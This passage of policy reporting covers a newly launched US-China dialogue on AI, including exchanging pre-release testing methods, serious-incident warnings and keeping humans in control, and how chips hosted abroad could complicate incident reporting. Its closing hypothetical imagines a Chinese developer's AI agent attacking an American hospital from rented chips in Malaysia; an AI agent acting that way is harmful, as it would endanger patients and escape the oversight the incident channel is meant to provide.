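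The US-China dialogue on AI had begun by 11 November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. It quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The topics he listed also included warnings about serious incidents and keeping humans in control, but not verification of training.

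Hosted chips could complicate even the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. If a Chinese developer's AI agent attacked an American hospital from rented chips in Malaysia, the host might notice first. Malaysia is not part of the channel, so the warning would reach Washington only if the developer told Beijing or the Malaysian authorities contacted Washington directly.
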